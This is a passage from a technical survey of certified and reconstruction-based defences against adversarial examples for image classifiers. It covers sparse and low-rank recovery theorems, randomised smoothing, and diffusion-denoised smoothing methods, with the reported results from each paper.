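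All the attacks on the full system used BPDA with the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this works fairly well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, and much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change it a lot. PurSAMERE may move an image by up to 3, further than an attack at 8/255 can. Robust accuracy under 20-step BPDA rose from 48.2% to 69.1% as ρ increased from 2 to 3. A larger ρ gives the search more room to remove the perturbation, but it also weakens the attack by making the identity a worse approximation. The experiments cannot separate these two effects. Hoang and colleagues do not report an attack that differentiates through the 232 steps or any gradient-free attack.

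## Recovery theorems for sparse, low-rank and subspace data

The projection bounds fail for a generator because nobody can prove that the search found the nearest clean image. If clean data have a simpler structure, a fast algorithm sometimes provably comes close to the right answer. Many of the tools come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements.

### Attacks on a few pixels

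A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns, with one coefficient for each pattern. Photographs are nearly sparse in this form, though not as lists of pixel values. JPEG compression relies on most of their DCT coefficients being close to zero.

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, used this property against an attacker who may change at most t pixels, each by any amount. The number of changed pixels is called the l0 norm of the attack. Stickers on a road sign are a physical example. There are not many defences against such attacks, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes. Write F for the transform, x̂ = Fx for the clean image's coefficients and e for the attack. The defender sees

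y = F⁻¹x̂ + e,

where x̂ is nearly k-sparse and e is t-sparse, and wants the k largest entries of x̂.

Without further assumptions, y could split into an image and an attack in infinitely many ways. Sparsity rules out nearly all of them, because a pattern built from a few waves spreads over the whole image and cannot look like a handful of changed pixels. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. A matrix M has the property with constant δ if

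(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Mv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every sufficiently sparse vector v. Here v stacks x̂ on top of e, and M = [F⁻¹ I] turns the coefficients into an image and adds the attack. If two different sparse splits gave the same y, M would send their difference to zero. The difference is itself sparse, so the property forbids this whenever δ is below 1.

The recovery algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two steps:

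1. Subtract the estimated attack from y, apply the transform and keep the k largest coefficients.
2. Subtract the estimated image from y and keep the t largest remaining pixel values as the new estimate of the attack.

Bafna and colleagues prove that the error in the k coefficients soon falls to at most a constant times

√(kt/n) · ‖tail of x̂‖,

where n is the number of pixels and the tail is everything outside the k largest coefficients. The size of the attack does not appear in this bound. If the image is exactly k-sparse, the algorithm converges to it whatever the attacker did to the t pixels.

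The proof requires t to be at most a constant multiple of n/k. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, point out that the original theorem omits this condition. They work out the constants and require 27ckt < n, where c is at least 1 and depends on the transform. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so kt can be at most 29. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients in their MNIST experiments, so this version of the guarantee would not cover even one changed pixel. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's MNIST test of recovery within the theorem's limits used k = 4 and t = 3. A looser version of their guarantee requires only 8ckt < n, but its error bound grows with the size of the attack.

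The algorithm works far outside the range covered by the proof. Bafna and colleagues trained classifiers on images reduced to their largest coefficients, which lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and less than 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. They then tried the saliency-map attack, which picks the pixels that most affect the label, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that will fool the classifier.

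| Dataset and attack | Clean | Attacked | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, saliency map, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, saliency map, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

In the Carlini–Wagner tests, the recovery algorithm was given the exact number of changed pixels in each image, which a real defender would not know. Neither attack took the recovery step into account. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could look for an image that becomes adversarial after correction, and they suggest starting the algorithm from random values to prevent this. That may not help much, because their guarantee holds for every starting point, so where it applies, all the random starts end up close to the same answer.

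Larger images are less sparse. For 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet images, Bafna and colleagues did not train on compressed images because this would have lost too much accuracy. They tested a printed-patch attack about 80 pixels across, far larger than the theorem allows, and corrected each image by searching for the block whose removal left it sparsest. Accuracy on 700 images fell from 76.4% to 12.0% with the patch and rose to 59.7% after correction.

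### Attacks measured in other norms

Dhaliwal and Hambrook call this general approach the Compressive Recovery Defense and extend it to l2 and l-infinity attacks. For l2 attacks they use basis pursuit. It picks the coefficient vector with the smallest l1 norm, which tends to be sparse, from all those whose images lie within η of the attacked image. If the clean image is exactly k-sparse and the attack has l2 norm at most η, the result lies within 6η of the clean image.

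This guarantee is weak. The attacked image is already within η of the clean one, so the theorem's bound is six times the maximum error without reconstruction. The triangle inequality alone gives a bound of 2η for any image that basis pursuit could return, sparse or not. Sparsity helps if the error is measured in the l1 norm, where the bound is 4√k · η. With k = 40 coefficients on MNIST, this is about 25η, compared with up to 28η for the attacked image without reconstruction.

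For l-infinity attacks, Dhaliwal and Hambrook use the Dantzig selector, which limits the largest coefficient of the mismatch. Its l2 error is at most 6√k · η₂, where η₂ is the largest coefficient of the attack after the transform. An attack spread over many waves has a small η₂, but an attacker who puts the whole change into a single wave can raise η₂ to as much as √n times the pixel budget, making the bound far larger than the attack. They therefore add a constraint that keeps every reconstructed pixel within the budget of its attacked value, and so within twice the budget of its clean value.

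Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.9% accurate on clean images. A Carlini–Wagner l2 attack of average length 0.12 reduced accuracy to 8.7%, and basis pursuit raised it to 72.3%. An iterative l-infinity attack of size 0.015, roughly 4/255, reduced accuracy to 7.4%, and the Dantzig selector raised it to only 49.4%. They also tested a single-pixel attack, enlarging the images to 125 by 125 pixels so that the few-pixel theorem would apply with 275 coefficients per colour channel. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and recovery raised it to 71.8%.

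Dhaliwal and Hambrook argue that an attack through the recovery step looks hard to construct, but they did not try one. BPDA would be a natural choice. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) describes a follow-up that chooses among recovery algorithms as it runs, based on the remaining error. It also adds a modified basis pursuit with performance bounds for l0 and l-infinity attacks.

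### The encoder gap

A certificate for the label has to connect the recovered signal to the classifier. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, do this by classifying the sparse code itself instead of an image rebuilt from it. Their model learns a dictionary D of patterns, called atoms, each of length 1. The code for an image x is

φ(x) = the z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

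and a linear classifier reads the label from it. A larger λ makes the code sparser. An atom is active if its entry in the code is non-zero.

The residual, x − Dφ(x), is the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. Every active atom has an absolute correlation of exactly λ with the residual, and no atom has a higher one. An atom whose absolute correlation is well below λ is therefore far from becoming active. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)-th smallest value of λ minus the absolute correlation across all atoms, so all but s of the atoms are at least τₛ away from becoming active.

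A large gap τₛ limits how far an attack can move the code. The residual is the projection of x onto the convex set of vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ. An attack of length ν therefore moves the residual by at most ν, and since atoms have length 1, it changes each correlation by at most ν. If τₛ is above 2ν, which is more than this argument needs, the clean and attacked codes use only atoms from the same set of s. If small groups of atoms also do not overlap too much, the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ), where ηₛ is a restricted isometry constant for the dictionary.

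The label is safe if this movement is too small to close the classifier's margin ρ, the lead of its highest score over the next. The certificate covers every l2 attack of length up to

min( τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c ),

where c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The defender can try every s and keep the largest radius. Computing ηₛ exactly is generally intractable, so in practice an upper bound based on correlations between atoms takes its place.

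The gap can be measured for each image, unlike a requirement that every image be exactly sparse. Sulam and colleagues found positive gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 when s was large enough. They computed certificates for 200 MNIST test images, using 256 atoms, and reported certified accuracy comparable to randomised smoothing. Their certificate is deterministic and much quicker to compute. However, τₛ cannot exceed λ, so the radius cannot exceed λ/2. Their two models used λ = 0.2 and 0.3, which limits the radius to 0.1 and 0.15 for images scaled to length at most 1. A larger λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder.

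Sulam and colleagues also bound how much higher the model's loss under attack can be on new images than on its training images. The bound grows with √(dp/m), for d pixels, p atoms and m training images. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and MNIST's 60,000 training images, this factor is about 1.8 times the largest possible loss, even before the logarithmic terms, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for their MNIST model.

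### Low-rank projection and the infinity-to-2 norm

Low-rank data lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) find such a subspace by principal component analysis and project each image onto it before classification. For CIFAR-10 they keep 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, with a small reconstruction error. The projection is easy to compute exactly and removes the component of an attack that is orthogonal to the subspace.

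The benefit against an l-infinity attack depends on how the subspace lies relative to the coordinate axes. Awasthi and colleagues measure this by the infinity-to-2 operator norm of the projection Π:

‖Π‖∞→2 = the largest ‖Πz‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1.

The norm ‖Π‖∞→2 is the greatest l2 length that an l-infinity attack of size 1 can have after projection by Π. If the whole system withstands l2 attacks up to size r, it withstands l-infinity attacks up to size r/‖Π‖∞→2. This is because only the projection Πz of an attack z reaches the classifier, so z has the same effect as the l2 attack Πz, whose length is at most ‖Π‖∞→2 times the l-infinity size of z.

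The simplest case is projection onto a single direction u of length 1, where the projected attack has length |u · z|. The attacker maximises this length by setting each entry of z to 1 or −1 to match the sign of the corresponding entry of u, which gives |u₁| + … + |uₙ|, the l1 norm of u. The norm is 1 if u lies along one coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 colour values, so if u is spread evenly over them, each entry is 1/√3,072 and the norm is √3,072, or about 55.4.

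An l2 radius of 0.5 thus becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.009 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Both projections have rank one, so low rank alone is not enough to improve the conversion. The even direction gives no better conversion than no projection, because the attacker can change every value slightly and the changes add up. This direction also corresponds to a picture's overall brightness, which any faithful reconstruction needs to keep.

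For a projection of rank r, the norm lies between √r and √n. The lower limit holds because an attack with random signs has an average squared length of r after projection. Awasthi and colleagues look for subspaces with a small norm by choosing directions that are sparse in the DCT representation. Computing the norm is NP-hard, so they use a relaxation that gives a guaranteed upper limit. Their CIFAR-10 projection has rank 600 and a norm of at most 30.2, not far above the minimum of 24.5 for that rank. For the same l2 radius, this makes the certified l-infinity radius about 1.8 times as large as dividing by √n would.

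The certificate bounds the change in DCT coefficients, though, while the usual benchmarks bound the change in pixels. Brightening every pixel of one colour channel by 8/255 changes a single DCT coefficient by about 1. With an l2 radius of 0.5, the certificate covers changes of only 0.017. Awasthi and colleagues defend the choice by showing that large changes to a few DCT coefficients can be visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09.

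Low-rank structure also helps with l2 certificates obtained by sampling noise, because the classifier can tolerate stronger noise if the noise stays inside the subspace. On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues compared models with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1. Clean accuracy was about 65% with projection and 50% without it. At very small radii, the method without projection did better because projection discards some useful detail.

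### Recovering the attack along with the image

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓₚ attacks*, assume structure in the attack as well as in the image. They build one dictionary from training images, with a block for each class, and another from attacks on those images, with a block for each combination of class and attack type (l1, l2 or l-infinity). They then write the attacked image as

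x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

and look for the coefficients that use as few blocks as possible, by minimising the sum of the blocks' l2 norms. The selected blocks indicate both the true class and the type of attack, and D_s c_s is the cleaned image.

Their theorem guarantees that the correct blocks are recovered if their covering radius is smaller than the smallest angle between the subspace they generate and any example from the other blocks. The covering radius is an angle that is small when the examples in the correct blocks are well spread over that subspace. Recovery is therefore easiest when each class has varied examples and the classes and attack types point in clearly different directions.

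The argument for the attack dictionary relies on ReLU networks being linear plus a constant within each of many regions of input space. Loss gradients at points in the same region lie in a common subspace, so gradients at training images can reproduce the gradient at a test image if the region contains training images of the right class. But an l-infinity attack uses only the signs of the gradient, which need not lie in the subspace that the training attacks span. An attacker who knows the dictionary can also choose a perturbation outside it. Bafna and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, covers every change to t pixels.

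Photographs of one person in a fixed pose under changing light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so they fit the assumption on images unusually well. Thaker and colleagues used the Extended Yale B dataset, which has photographs of 38 people. Three attacks reduced a network's accuracy from 96.3% to an average of 24.3%, but the block-sparse classifier was 96.3% accurate on the same attacked images. Without the attack dictionary, it averaged 70.3%. It identified the attack type correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

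A few nearby training images can approximate each image of a handwritten digit, although the images of one digit do not form a linear subspace. On MNIST, the block-sparse classifier was 94% accurate on clean images and averaged 82.8% under the three attacks. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison averaged 73.6%, but it was more accurate than the block-sparse classifier on the l-infinity attack used in its training (90.3% versus 77.3%). The attacks follow the gradient of a neural network and do not target the block-sparse recovery, so these figures do not show how accurate the classifier would be against an adaptive attacker.

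### Certificates for a union of subspaces

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. Suppose that images have n dimensions and length at most 1, and that a classifier errs on at most a fraction δ of them under l2 attacks of size ε. Then at least one class has all but a fraction δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). The converse needs the stronger condition that the classes occupy sets that barely overlap even after each has grown by 2ε. A robust classifier then exists, but the theorem gives no method for finding it.

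In high dimensions, a set can have a very small volume without having much structure. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 divides its volume by about e^324. The first theorem therefore gives little reason to expect natural images to lie near subspaces, as Pal and colleagues assume next.

They assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace and that the training images lie exactly on these subspaces. Their classifier scales an input x by a constant λ and projects it onto the set of all d for which |sᵢ · d| ≤ 1 for every training image sᵢ. This set is a convex polyhedron, and each training image contributes a pair of opposite faces. The training images for which the projected point d satisfies |sᵢ · d| = 1 are active, and they vote on the label.

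All the points directly outside one face project onto that face, so they share the same active images and label, and the certified region is that whole block of space. For example, two training images from different classes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give a square polyhedron with corners at (±1, ±1). With λ = 10, the input (0.8, 0.05) becomes (8, 0.5) and projects to (1, 0.5), where only the first image is active. The label stays the same as long as the input's first entry is at least 0.1 and its second is between −0.1 and 0.1. The attacker can lower the first entry by 0.7, or raise it without limit, without changing the label, but a certified ball around the input could have a radius of only 0.05.

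On MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1, Pal and colleagues searched their own certified regions for attacks on a randomised-smoothing classifier. Attacks of size about 0.4 reduced that classifier's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing, while their own classifier could still certify correct labels. This comparison favours their method because it considers only perturbations that their certificate already covers. They also searched for perturbations that smoothing certifies but that lie outside their certified polyhedron, and they describe the two methods as complementary. Smoothing their classifier also gives it an ordinary l2 certificate.

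Linear subspaces meet at the origin, so faint images from different classes can be arbitrarily close together. Scaling every image to length 1 removes the faint images but does not separate subspaces that share a direction. Pal and colleagues concede that real datasets may not lie on linear subspaces and that clean training images may be unavailable. They hope to extend the method to curved sets of images.

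## Statistical certificates from adding noise and then denoising

The recovery theorems apply to data with a simple known structure, such as sparse signals or subspaces. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers on noisy copies of an input, requires no assumptions about the data, the classifier or the reconstructor. The share of copies that agree gives a radius within which, with high probability, no attack can change the majority answer. Computing the radius takes thousands of classifications per image.

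### The certified radius

Call the original classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label f is most likely to give to x + noise, where the noise adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer at x and at x + δ for every attack with l2 length

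‖δ‖ < R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and p_B is the probability that it gives the second most common label, B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows how often f answers A within the original cloud, but not where in the cloud it does so, and has to allow for the worst arrangement. Moving the cloud makes points far out in the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely. The base classifier that suffers most is therefore one that answers A up to a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else beyond it. For A to have probability p_A, this boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack brings the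 centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

By the same argument, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). The lower bound for A stays above this upper bound for B exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than R. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, R is 0.37.

Earlier analyses of smoothing gave smaller radii than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the two probabilities alone. For any attack longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities at x whose smoothed version changes its prediction under that attack.

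The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 norm of about 14, compared with the usual l2 attack budget of 0.5. The base classifier has to recognise images despite this noise, and a denoiser can help it do so.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
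2. Classify n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit p on the candidate's true probability that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck. The fourth step uses 1 − p as an upper limit for p_B, which reduces the formula for R to σΦ⁻¹(p).

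The usual choices on CIFAR-10 are n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. If the candidate's true probability is p, all n copies agree on it with probability pⁿ. When they all agree, the lower limit is therefore the p for which pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this is about 3.8, so the radius is about 3.8σ, the largest any classifier can get from this many copies. The radius is about 2.3σ if 99% of the copies agree and about 1.3σ if 90% agree. A million copies in full agreement would raise the maximum only to about 4.35σ.

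With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero however good the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image. Researchers usually test σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and report the best certified accuracy at each radius, so one row of a results table may combine results from three different systems.

The failure probability α is calculated over the defender's own noise draws. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label and a radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors.

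A deployed system may receive an image that someone has already attacked. If the radius it certifies around that image is larger than the attacker's budget, the unseen original lies within the radius and gets the same label, though that label may still be wrong.

A system that needs only a label can use far fewer copies. It counts votes for the two most common labels and abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split. A two-sided test at the 0.001 level requires at least eleven copies, even when the vote is unanimous. But an attack just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and a system with few copies may then abstain.

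### Denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it, so the base classifier becomes f(D(x + noise)).

They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using two objectives. The first, mean squared error, rewards the denoiser for returning an image close to the original. The second, the stability objective, rewards it when the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The stability objective did better on CIFAR-10 when they had access to the classifier's gradients. Without that access, they trained the denoiser against other classifiers as stand-ins, which let them add certificates to four commercial image-recognition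 services.

On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% with smoothing alone. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%, or 31% without access to the network's gradients. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the figures were 7% without a denoiser, 56% with one and 59% for the network trained on noisy images.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, deterministic or random, so it covers a denoiser followed by a network without a new proof. The certificate applies to the whole procedure of adding noise, denoising, classifying and voting. Salman and colleagues point out that the original classifier on its own is no more robust than before.

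The theorem limits only how much the vote can shift under attack, not how far the denoised image can move, which the projection bounds are meant to limit. The denoiser may turn some noisy copies of a cat into dogs, and an attack may change which copies these are. A denoiser that returned the same cat photograph for every input would get the largest possible certified radius every time, although the system would label everything as a cat.

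A weak denoiser lowers certified accuracy but cannot invalidate the certificate. The denoiser also has an easier task than a reconstructor in an ordinary defence, because it has to remove Gaussian noise of known size that the defender added, rather than a perturbation that an attacker designed. Obfuscated gradients don't undermine the certificate, because it does not depend on any attack failing.

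### Diffusion models as denoisers

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model, the type of generator that DiffPure uses. A diffusion model has already learned to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, so they only had to find the step whose noise level matches σ.

As in DiffPure, the model expects an image faded by a factor √ᾱ with noise of size √(1 − ᾱ) added, where ᾱ depends on the step. Smoothing produces x plus noise of size σ. Multiplying this by √ᾱ gives the right amount of image and noise of size √ᾱ · σ. The noise sizes match if ᾱσ² = 1 − ᾱ, and so

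ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²).

The defender picks the step with this value of ᾱ, scales the noisy image by √ᾱ and passes it to the model. The noise level must be doubled before calculating ᾱ because these diffusion models represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1 used for the radius. Noise of 0.25 on the narrower scale is 0.5 on the model's scale, which gives ᾱ = 0.8. A radius computed on the model's scale must be halved to convert it back.

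DiffPure takes many small reverse steps, but Carlini and colleagues call the model once and use its direct estimate of the clean image. This is much faster and also made the classifiers more accurate. Each step of the usual reverse process adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model then fills in new details. The one-step estimate is blurrier than the result of this process but usually faithful to the original, while the sharper image may show a different object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that errors accumulate over several denoising steps.

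Randomness seems to be the main problem with denoising in many steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic 18-step sampler on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 model evaluations per image instead of one.

The main CIFAR-10 results used an off-the-shelf vision transformer, pretrained on a much larger image collection and 97.9% accurate on clean images. The ImageNet results used BEiT, a large transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy. Neither model had any robustness training. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. On ImageNet it was 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result.

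The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier system, which had a classifier trained for smoothing. The diffusion model begins to generate content from the wrong class at the noise level that such a radius requires. The noise also lowers clean accuracy, which fell on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% without smoothing to 88.1% at σ = 0.25 and 49.5% at σ = 1.0.

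Some of the gain came from the classifier's extra training data. With a network trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%. Fine-tuning that network on noised and denoised images raised it to 63.8%, slightly above the off-the-shelf transformer. This fine-tuning, which used no adversarial examples, only adapted the network to the denoiser's blurry output. Researchers call the mismatch between that output and the original training images covariate shift.

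Training on many noise levels also made the denoiser better at each one. Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, and the transformer correctly classified 60.1% of the images it denoised at that level. The transformer classified 72.3% correctly when the denoiser had been trained on the usual full range of noise.

### DensePure: several reverse runs and a vote

In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) returned to the random reverse process but ran it 40 times for each noisy copy. Each run takes ten steps and ends in a classification, and the majority label becomes that copy's vote. The 40 runs together form one random base classifier, so the smoothing certificate still applies.

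Their theory describes an ideal reverse process. Starting from an attacked image xₐ, it produces a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp( −‖x − xₐ‖² / 2σ² ),

where p is the density of clean images. Likely outputs are therefore images that are common in the data and close to xₐ. Now suppose that the reconstruction is always the single x with the highest density. An image x₀ with the correct label beats an image x₁ with a wrong label if

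(xₐ − x₀) · (x₁ − x₀) < σ² log( p(x₀)/p(x₁) ) + ½‖x₁ − x₀‖².

For a given pair, this condition puts xₐ on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy it when x₀ is paired with every wrongly labelled image lie on the correct side of all these boundaries, so they form a convex region. The set of inputs mapped back to the correct label is the union of these regions over all correctly labelled images x₀.

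If clean data consist of the points 0 and 1 and both are equally common, the boundary is at 0.5, as it is for projection to the nearest point. If 0 is three times as common as 1 and σ = 0.5, the boundary moves to about 0.77. The rule then withstands larger attacks on inputs at 0 but only smaller ones on inputs at 1.

The theorem suggests that the region can be much larger than a ball around one image, but nobody can use it to compute a radius for a photograph, because that would require knowing the true density of images. Finding the largest ball inside the union is also typically NP-hard. The vote in DensePure can also differ from the theorem's rule. If one cat image has probability 0.2 and eight dog images have probability 0.1 each, the most probable image is a cat, but most runs will produce a dog, so the vote will favour dog. The certified accuracies that Xiao and colleagues report all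 come from the smoothing formula.

The DensePure paper tested its method on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and re-ran the one-step method on the same images with the same diffusion models and classifiers. On CIFAR-10, DensePure raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 64.6% at radius 0.5 and from 31.0% to 37.4% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.0% at radius 1.0 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2.0. More reverse steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote, because each step added randomness, but raised it with the vote.

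Carlini and colleagues originally reported 63.0% on the full CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 56.2% in the re-run, and 54.3% on ImageNet, compared with 59.8% in the re-run. These differences are about as large as DensePure's gains, so comparisons between papers are much less reliable than comparisons on the same images.

### DiffSmooth: robustly trained classifiers behind the denoiser

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *DiffSmooth* that simply putting a denoiser in front of a classifier already trained for smoothing lowers its certified accuracy. They tested classifiers trained on noisy images and classifiers trained by SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training for smoothed classifiers. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, a ResNet-50 trained by SmoothAdv had a certified accuracy of 42.2% without a denoiser. With a one-step diffusion denoiser, the better of the two kinds of classifier reached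 only 29.6%, compared with 33.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 behind the same denoiser.

These classifiers learned from noisy images, but the denoiser gives them smooth ones, so DiffSmooth adds some noise back. After denoising a copy, it makes 21 versions with a smaller amount of fresh noise, averages the classifier's confidence in each label across them, and takes the top label as that copy's vote. This step raised the SmoothAdv classifier's certified accuracy to 48.2%. The extra noise helped only after denoising. When Zhang and colleagues kept it but removed the diffusion model, results hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and fell sharply on ImageNet.

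On CIFAR-10, the gain over adversarial training alone was moderate. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 57.2% for SmoothAdv without a denoiser to 62.8% for DiffSmooth with SmoothAdv classifiers, and at radius 1.0 it rose from 37.6% to 41.2%. For classifiers trained with additional unlabelled images, it rose from 63.2% to 65.6% and from 39.4% to 43.6%. These results, which do not depend on the choice of attack, are evidence that reconstruction and adversarial training can strengthen each other. However, the benefit required changing the classifier's input as well as adding a denoiser.

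Zhang and colleagues also analyse why denoising helps. One theorem tightens DiffPure's bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but the certificate does not rely on it.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object that DiffSmooth depends on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing, which they consider risky against attackers. They do not name the assumptions. The objection may apply to the explanation of why the method works, but it is hard to see how it applies to the certificate, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires only a random function, and the denoising, extra noise and averaging together form one.

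### Consistency Purification and adaptive denoising

The one-step diffusion estimate is blurry because it approximates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Consistency Purification* with clean data at −1 and 1. Given a noisy value x and noise of size t, the average is tanh(x/t²). For x = 0.5 and t = 1, this is 0.46, which is not close to either clean point.

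Li and colleagues use a consistency model, a network trained to jump to the end of a deterministic reverse process in a single pass. In the example, it sends every positive input to 1 and every negative input to −1. For photographs, the output should be sharp and realistic, but it may show something other than what was in the original. They therefore fine-tune the model on noisy images to bring its output closer to the original, according to a network trained to measure visual similarity.

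They also prove that the probability of the output landing farther than r from the original is at most the average distance divided by r. This is Markov's inequality, which holds for any non-negative quantity. A smaller average distance is desirable because it lowers this bound, but the bound doesn't certify any individual image.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.6% with the one-step diffusion model and 59.8% with the consistency model. Fine-tuning the consistency model raised it to 62.4%, fine-tuning the classifier instead gave 63.4%, and fine-tuning both gave 64.8%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 15% to 21%, but that test used only 100 images, so the gain is six images.

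Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing changes the way the input enters the system. The other methods add noise to the input once and then denoise it. This method starts from pure noise and runs the reverse process, pulling the model's estimate of the clean image x̂ towards the actual input x at each step:

x̂ ← x̂ + s · (x − x̂), with s between 0 and 1.

Each step that uses the input gives the attacker some influence, which the noise added in that step partly hides. Shpilevskiy and colleagues measure this influence with tools from differential privacy, the study of how much a random procedure reveals about its input. A step that multiplies the input by a and adds noise of size b contributes (a/b)² to a running total for each pixel. The method stops using the input before any pixel's total exceeds 1/σ², the amount contributed by adding noise of size σ once. The rest of the process may depend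 on earlier results without giving the attacker more influence, so the radius formula stays the same.

The experiments covered 250 ImageNet images at high noise levels. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tabulate certified accuracy only at radius zero, which is the share of images that the system labels correctly without abstaining.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
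| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The adaptive method improved on one-step denoising at the two higher noise levels but not at σ = 1.0. It beat DensePure by two or three images. The single-vote version had a small advantage over one-step denoising at radius zero, which shrank at larger radii. Voting raised certified accuracy but slightly reduced clean accuracy, because it makes the system more consistent on difficult images even where its most common answer is wrong.

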